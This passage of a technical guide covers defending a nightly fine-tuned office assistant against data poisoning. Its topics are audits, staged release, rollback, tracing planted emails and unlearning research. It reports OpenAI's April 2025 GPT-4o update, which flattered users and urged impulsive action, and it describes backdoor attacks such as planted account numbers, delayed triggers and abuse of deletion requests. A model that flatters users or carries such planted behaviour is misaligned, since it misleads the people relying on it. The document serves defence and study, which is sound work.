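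| Trait readings, Kaplan | Two language models given varying shares of harmful advice | No, each version had one training run |
| Matched copy, Haselhorst and colleagues | Language models with 7 to 9 billion weights | No |
| Directions in the weights, Zhong and Raghunathan | Backdoored models and models trained to forget a subject | No |
| Trigger from weights, Khilar | Very small language models | No |
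| Trigger scanner, Microsoft | Language models with 270 million to 14 billion weights | No |
| Auditing agent, Egler and colleagues | 13 separate fine-tuning jobs | No |
| Change at each layer, Pawlak and colleagues | Image classifiers | Yes, with large, heavily poisoned stages |

Hu and Duan also tested their check, which compares successive changes to the weights, on a sequence of image tasks. Nobody in these studies tried to find a few planted emails in a language model's nightly updates. Before relying on one of these methods, an operator should try it on the spare copy with the invented supplier, because a method that misses the false account number the operator planted is unlikely to find an attacker's.

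Until then, comparing the current adapter with an old reference is probably better than inspecting one night's change. Fifty nights of planted text should leave a larger trace than one, but so will fifty nights of genuine mail.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after a far more extensive audit than a small company could afford. Although nobody had poisoned the update, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

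OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. In the first, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second describes several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

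Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The small number of users who tried the candidate in a live comparison seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the danger of flattery for some time, yet no test in the release process measured it, and OpenAI hadn't explicitly told its hands-on testers to look for it. Some of those testers still said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

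The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Some of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users therefore had the flattering model for up to five days.

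The live comparison was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI judged such comparisons partly by thumbs-up clicks, and it had just trained the model partly to earn them. The small company would make the same mistake if it trained the assistant on staff ratings and then approved each update because staff rated it highly. A planted preference could pass that check if it made the assistant sound more confident or helpful.

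A persona vector for flattery might have shown the shift, but only if someone had thought to check for it, and nobody had included even an ordinary flattery test. The testers noticed that something seemed off without being told what to look for. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. A small company can easily adopt this rule by letting the office manager reject an update that seems odd. A needless rejection does little harm, because the old version still works and the company can train on the night's mail later.

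### Releasing the candidate in stages

A small company could run the updated version alongside the current one for a day. Both would answer every request, but staff would see only the current version's answers. A program would list the disagreements, with any about payments at the top. The updated version must not be able to send emails or change records during this trial.

The trial uses real documents, which written tests can't fully imitate. If the trigger is an order code that appears on one vendor's invoices, the operator's test questions won't contain it, but the vendor's next invoice might. An attacker can still withhold the trigger until after the release.

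A trial with few users is slow to reveal rare faults. If staff make 30 requests a day, a behaviour that appears on 1% of them has a 26% chance of showing up within a day and an 88% chance within a week. OpenAI could get much larger samples from its users and still missed the problem, so the company running the trial should decide beforehand which differences would stop a release.

A week-long trial doesn't fit between nightly releases, but the company could keep training every night and release a new version only once a week. It would have 52 releases a year to audit instead of 365, and at a 1% false-alarm rate it could expect a false alarm about once every two years. The vendor's half-point a night would add up to 3.5 points between releases. Catching that reliably would still take more than 200 questions, but about 2,000 instead of 100,000. The assistant would take up to a week longer to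 learn from recent mail, though it could search that mail in the meantime.

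## Rolling back and repairing a poisoned model

Suppose the office manager discovers on day 50 that an attacker has been sending the small company's assistant five planted items a day since day 1, so the assistant has trained on 250 of them. Further training on genuine mail might weaken the effect, but some planted behaviour survives clean training. It is safer to return to a version from before the attack and retrain it on everything except the planted items.

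### The order of work

1. Stop the nightly updates, and stop the assistant from sending emails or changing records by itself. Keep a copy of the poisoned version and the logs, because tracing methods need both.
2. Restore a version from before the first planted item, in this case day 0. Staff can work with it in the meantime and search for anything it hasn't learned.
3. Find the planted items in the training log.
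4. Retrain the restored version on the remaining items, using the original settings.
5. Check the result with the usual audit and with questions about whatever the attacker wanted to change.
6. Close the route the attacker used, then resume the nightly updates.

The company should restore the old version before it looks for the planted items, because the search may take days. Swapping one small adapter for another takes minutes, but OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o.

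If the retrained assistant still gives the false account number, staff should ask again with search and stored notes switched off. If the answer is now correct, the false number is in a note or a document. If it is still wrong, the company has probably missed some planted items in the training data. Staff can compare the answers with those of the day 0 version, which has never trained on the company's mail.

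### What the company must have kept

The company can't subtract the planted emails' effect from the current weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that nobody has an efficient way to measure how one training item changed a neural network's weights. Each update also builds on the ones before it, so the changes on night 30 depend partly on what the attacker sent on night 1. The company can restore the earlier version exactly only if it saved a copy.

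The company therefore needs dated copies of the adapter and a copy of the exact base model underneath it. An adapter with 40 million weights is about 80 megabytes, so a year of nightly adapter copies would fit in 30 gigabytes.

It also needs an append-only log, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones. For each training item, the log should hold the text in the form the assistant trained on, its source label, the date the assistant first saw it, and every night it was in the training batch, including as replay. Neither the assistant nor a maintenance agent should have permission to edit this log. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) points out that an operator can use records of where data came from to trace a planted item to the person who supplied it, or to the weak point where it got in.

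Finally, the company must keep the training settings, such as the learning rate, the number of passes, the mask and the order of the items. Even with these, retraining may not produce identical weights, because training involves some randomness. The company should therefore compare the versions by how often they give certain answers, not by whether their weights match.

Keeping the log and saved versions creates privacy problems. If a client asks the company to erase their emails, the company may have to delete them from the log and retire every saved version trained on them. A company that deletes logged mail after 30 days can't replay the first 20 days of a 50-day attack.

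### Retraining takes about 25 minutes

After 50 nights the log contains 12,500 items. Without the 250 planted ones, 12,250 remain, or about 12 million tokens. Training takes roughly 6 operations per weight per token, 2 to make the prediction and 4 to compute the adjustments, so the total is

6 × 8 billion × 12.25 million ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

A processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish one pass through the data in about 25 minutes and three passes in about 75. Training only an adapter takes somewhat less time, because the program doesn't compute adjustments for the frozen weights.

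These figures assume that the company can reuse its formatted examples. If the poisoned assistant wrote the question-and-answer pairs, a frozen model should write them again, which would take more than an hour for 12 million tokens at 3,000 tokens a second. Even so, reading the log will take people far longer than the training.

If 1,000 companies had trained one model together, the log would contain 12.5 million items, and retraining would take about 17 days on one processor or four hours on 100. A provider could manage that, but the other 999 companies would lose the model's recent learning, at least temporarily, because of an attack through one customer. A model that trains on live reactions, as Cursor's does, is harder to rebuild because users were reacting to answers from versions the attack had already changed.

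The provider may not be able to read the training data. In federated learning, participants train on their own data and send the provider only the resulting changes to the model. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, present what they call the first forensic method for identifying the participants behind an attack on a model trained this way.

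### Finding the planted items

The company should start by searching its own log. Given one known planted item, it can look up other items that came from the same address or domain, or that contain the same account number, link or odd phrase. It can then follow the source labels to the notes, training pairs and staff replies that came from those items. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a standard keyword search, beats gradient-based tracing methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

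Searching works badly if the attacker used unrelated addresses and never repeated a phrase. Tracing methods start from the bad behaviour instead. Shan and colleagues begin with one input that the poisoned model gets wrong. Their program splits the training items into two clusters according to how they affect the weights, makes the model approximately forget one cluster, and tests the attack again. It treats the cluster as innocent if

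loss without the cluster ≤ loss with it,

where the loss measures how improbable the model finds the attacker's answer. In other words, the attack works at least as well without those items. The program sets the innocent cluster aside, splits the rest and repeats until it can't remove anything more.

In tests on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the items the program flagged were planted, and it found at least 96.8% of all the planted items. The average trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours, depending on the dataset. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing one item at a time, scored below 69% on both measures in one test and hadn't finished after 15 days on a larger dataset.

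Testing items in groups helps because removing one planted email changes very little while 249 others remain. The small company can measure a group's effect directly instead of approximating it, because retraining takes only about 25 minutes. It could remove half of its suspected senders, retrain, and see whether the false number disappears. With 64 suspects and one culprit, six runs would identify the culprit in two and a half hours. But if the attacker had addresses in both halves, the false number might persist through every run.

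Shan and colleagues' method traces only an attack that someone has noticed, so a second attacker's items would stay in the log. The default poisoning rate in its backdoor tests on image classifiers was also much higher than the company's, at 10% of the training data compared with 2%.

### Tracing methods for language models

Many tracing methods for language models rank training items by how closely each item's gradient matches the gradient for the bad answer. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes influence functions, which add a correction to this comparison, as highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining and prone to missing the effects of groups of training items.

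Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, got much better results from activations. Their method records the model's activations at the end of the prompt and the direction in which they would have to change for the model to begin the answer. It does this for the bad answer and for each training item, then ranks the training items by how closely they match the bad answer.

They planted 250 backdoor examples among 5,000 and trained adapters for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Of the 250 items their method ranked highest, 99.7% to 99.9% were planted. For the older methods, the figure was 4% to 8%, about what random guessing would achieve. In a test closer to the case of a false account number, 100 of 1,000 items contained a factual error, such as giving sodium's symbol for silver. The planted items made up 88% to 98% of the new method's top 100, compared with 34%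 to 53% for the best older method on each model. The new method could also identify the word responsible, which would help the company find a false number in a long email.

The planted items in these tests resembled one another and the behaviour under investigation. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of tracing general misbehaviour to code with security flaws. They compared 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 closely matched secure ones, using a gradient method that can process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight processors. The method's AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

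Even at 0.865, catching 90% of the planted items would mean discarding about 39% of the genuine ones, or roughly 4,800 emails and documents, if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width. Any method that scores items separately can also miss items that are harmful only in combination, as Clarke and colleagues found with poisoned number lists and clean ones.

The company can remove items on weak evidence, since losing a few dozen genuine emails from 12,250 hardly matters. It needs much stronger evidence to accuse a supplier. If tracing fails, it can retrain without any text from outsiders and keep that text in searchable storage.

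Retraining can fail to repair a model if some of the planted items are missed. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that identifying 80% of the manipulated data was not enough for retraining to remove the harm, even though only 1% of the training set was manipulated. If the small company found 80% of its planted items, 50 would remain, and in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 50 could plant a simple backdoor during fine-tuning.

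### Choosing a version when the start date is unknown

The company can find out when the answers changed by asking its saved versions the same 200 questions. If the change lasted once it appeared, the company could test the middle version first, then halve the range each time, and find the night it first appeared among 50 in about six tests.

But the attack began before the answers changed. Suppose the assistant first gives the false account number on day 30. The day 29 version passes every test, but it has already trained on 145 planted items and may need only a few more to learn the number. The company should restore the last version from before the first suspicious item entered training, not the last version that answered correctly. Testing may not detect a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, so in that case the company can only use the log to choose a version.

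An operator who can retrain cheaply should go back to day 0 whenever there is any doubt:

| Version restored | Items to replay, before removing planted ones | Training time | Planted items still in the restored version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 40 | 2,500 | 5 minutes | 200 |
| Day 29 | 5,250 | 11 minutes | 145 |
| Day 10 | 10,000 | 20 minutes | 50 |
| Day 0 | 12,500 | 25 minutes | 0 |

Restoring day 40 instead of day 0 would save 20 minutes but keep most of the poison. Even after a year, retraining on all 91,250 items would take only about three hours. The choice is harder for a large shared model, or for a company that has deleted part of its log and can't replay that part of the training. Such a company might restore the oldest version it can rebuild from, then compare its answers with the base model's on questions about payments and vendors.

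Rolling back to day 0 isn't safe if someone poisoned the base model before the company downloaded it. In that case the company needs a different base model. *Guardian Angels* proposes upgrading the underlying model periodically. Each upgrade would require a new adapter, which the operator could build from a log with the suspicious items removed.

### Training in shards to make deletion cheaper

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA training to make deletion faster. Like Levine and Feizi's voting defence, it splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote. Each model trains on its shard in slices, and the operator saves a copy of the model before adding each slice. To delete an item, the operator retrains only the affected shard's model, starting from the copy saved just before that item's slice was added.

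With 20 shards of 50 slices each, deletion was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, deletion was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about 2 points.

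Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for privacy requests and excluded poisoning from their study. Sharding saved time only when the number of deletions was less than three times the number of shards. With 20 shards, the limit is 60 deletions, and the small company has 250. If it assigned items to shards at random, every shard would almost certainly contain some of the attacker's mail. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also lists simultaneous deletions from several shards as a weakness of SISA.

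Assigning items by sender would keep everything from one attacker address in one shard, which the company could retrain in little more than a minute. But it would save only about 24 minutes per attack, and staff would have to use 20 weaker adapters every day. The voting is also a problem. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) points out that SISA's majority vote was made for classification and doesn't suit tasks such as generating data.

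The company's nightly saved versions already provide the benefit of slices. A provider that gives each customer a separate adapter can retrain one adapter and leave the others alone, which is the main benefit of shards, and it doesn't need a vote to combine their outputs.

### Unlearning instead of retraining

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen training items from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should reserve the term for methods whose result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without those items. Many methods only make a model stop giving certain answers. An assistant that refuses to discuss the supplier's account would pass a test that checks whether it repeats the false account number, but an assistant retrained without the poisoned items would give the correct number.

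Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method every poisoned item and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that they had fine-tuned on film reviews. They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data.

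In one test, 1,250 poisoned pictures among 50,000 reduced the classifier's general accuracy. The table gives its accuracy after each attempted repair:

| Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poisoned pictures | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean pictures | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a "student" copy against the original model | 84.2% |
| Further training of only the last layers | 63.8% |
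| Resetting the last layers and training them again | 43.3% |
| Reversed training on the poison, with or without clean training, or clean training with added noise | 10.0% |

With ten kinds of picture, 10% is no better than guessing. Further clean training came close to full retraining here, but it typically failed against targeted attacks, which change the answer only for chosen inputs. No method fully removed the targeted poison from either model. Reversed training weakened the targeted attack on the image classifier but brought no similar improvement in GPT-2. The small company faces a targeted attack, so the encouraging results in the table are a poor guide to whether it can repair its model.

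Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that a common test of unlearning can miss traces of deleted data. The test checks whether the model still treats the deleted items as familiar, and most unlearning methods did well on it. The researchers also added faint random noise to some training items and measured whether the model's gradients still matched that noise after unlearning. By this measure, traces of the deleted items remained.

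They suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned items move the weights further than ordinary items do, so a short repair may not fully reverse the change. Poison also moves the weights in directions that clean data hardly affects. Similarly, a backdoor survives when its gradient has little in common with the gradient for clean text. Experiments with simpler models supported both explanations.

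Other studies report better results, under narrower conditions. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a simple backdoor when the defender had identified only 10% of the manipulated items. The method weakens weights that matter much more to the unwanted items than to the rest of the data. It failed to remove the poison in image tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, which used stronger attacks, even though every poisoned item had been identified. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success depended heavily on the type of attack and its setting.

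*DUP* (2025) detects suspicious items, then trains an adapter that changes the poisoned model's answers to them while preserving its other answers. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses reversed training on models that summarise text. It measures summary quality every 10 steps and returns to the previous saved copy if quality falls below 95% of the original score. Repairing a model with about 1,000 poisoned items took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor. That is longer than the 25 minutes estimated for the small company's complete retraining, although the hardware and models differ.

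Unlearning is also poorly suited to a model that is fine-tuned every night, as the small company's assistant is. Yoon and colleagues review evidence that supposedly forgotten material can return after a small amount of further fine-tuning, or after quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory.

Attackers can exploit the repair itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) studies poisoning attacks that can make deletion slower and require more computation, even in unlearning methods that come with a guarantee. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker plants items that do little harm together, then asks the operator to delete some of them, which sets off the attack. The company should therefore audit the assistant after every deletion, including any that a stranger requests on privacy grounds.

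For the small company, even a perfect unlearning method that used 10% of the computation would save only about 22 minutes. Unlearning is more attractive for a large shared model, where it might serve as a temporary measure while the provider retrains.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring the day 0 weights doesn't recover a payment the assistant sent on day 30 or a price list it emailed to a stranger. The company should list every payment, changed contact and outgoing message from the past 50 days and check them, starting with those that involve the attacker's subject. It should contact its bank immediately, before it retrains anything.

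The poisoned assistant has also written emails, reports and meeting summaries, which staff may have saved under their own names. If the company trains on these documents, the model can relearn the false account number from a source the company trusts. The company should exclude everything the affected versions wrote from training, even on unrelated subjects, because training on such text can pass on their traits. It should also exclude staff ratings of those versions' answers.

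Changing the weights doesn't alter the stored notes, so they need a separate cleanup. The company can delete every note that came from a planted item, then search the remaining notes for the false number. It should also look for copies of the poisoned adapter in backups, test systems and other products, because a server that restarts from an old backup could put the poisoned version back into use weeks later.

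Some useful learning will disappear as well. Replaying the clean items restores most of it, but not anything staff taught the assistant in conversations that the company now has to exclude because they contain poisoned answers. To find these gaps, the company can ask the retrained assistant and the poisoned copy it saved as evidence the same 100 questions about real events from the past 50 days. If the poisoned copy gets 80 right and the retrained one gets 65, staff can write short, accurate notes on the missing subjects and add them to the next update.
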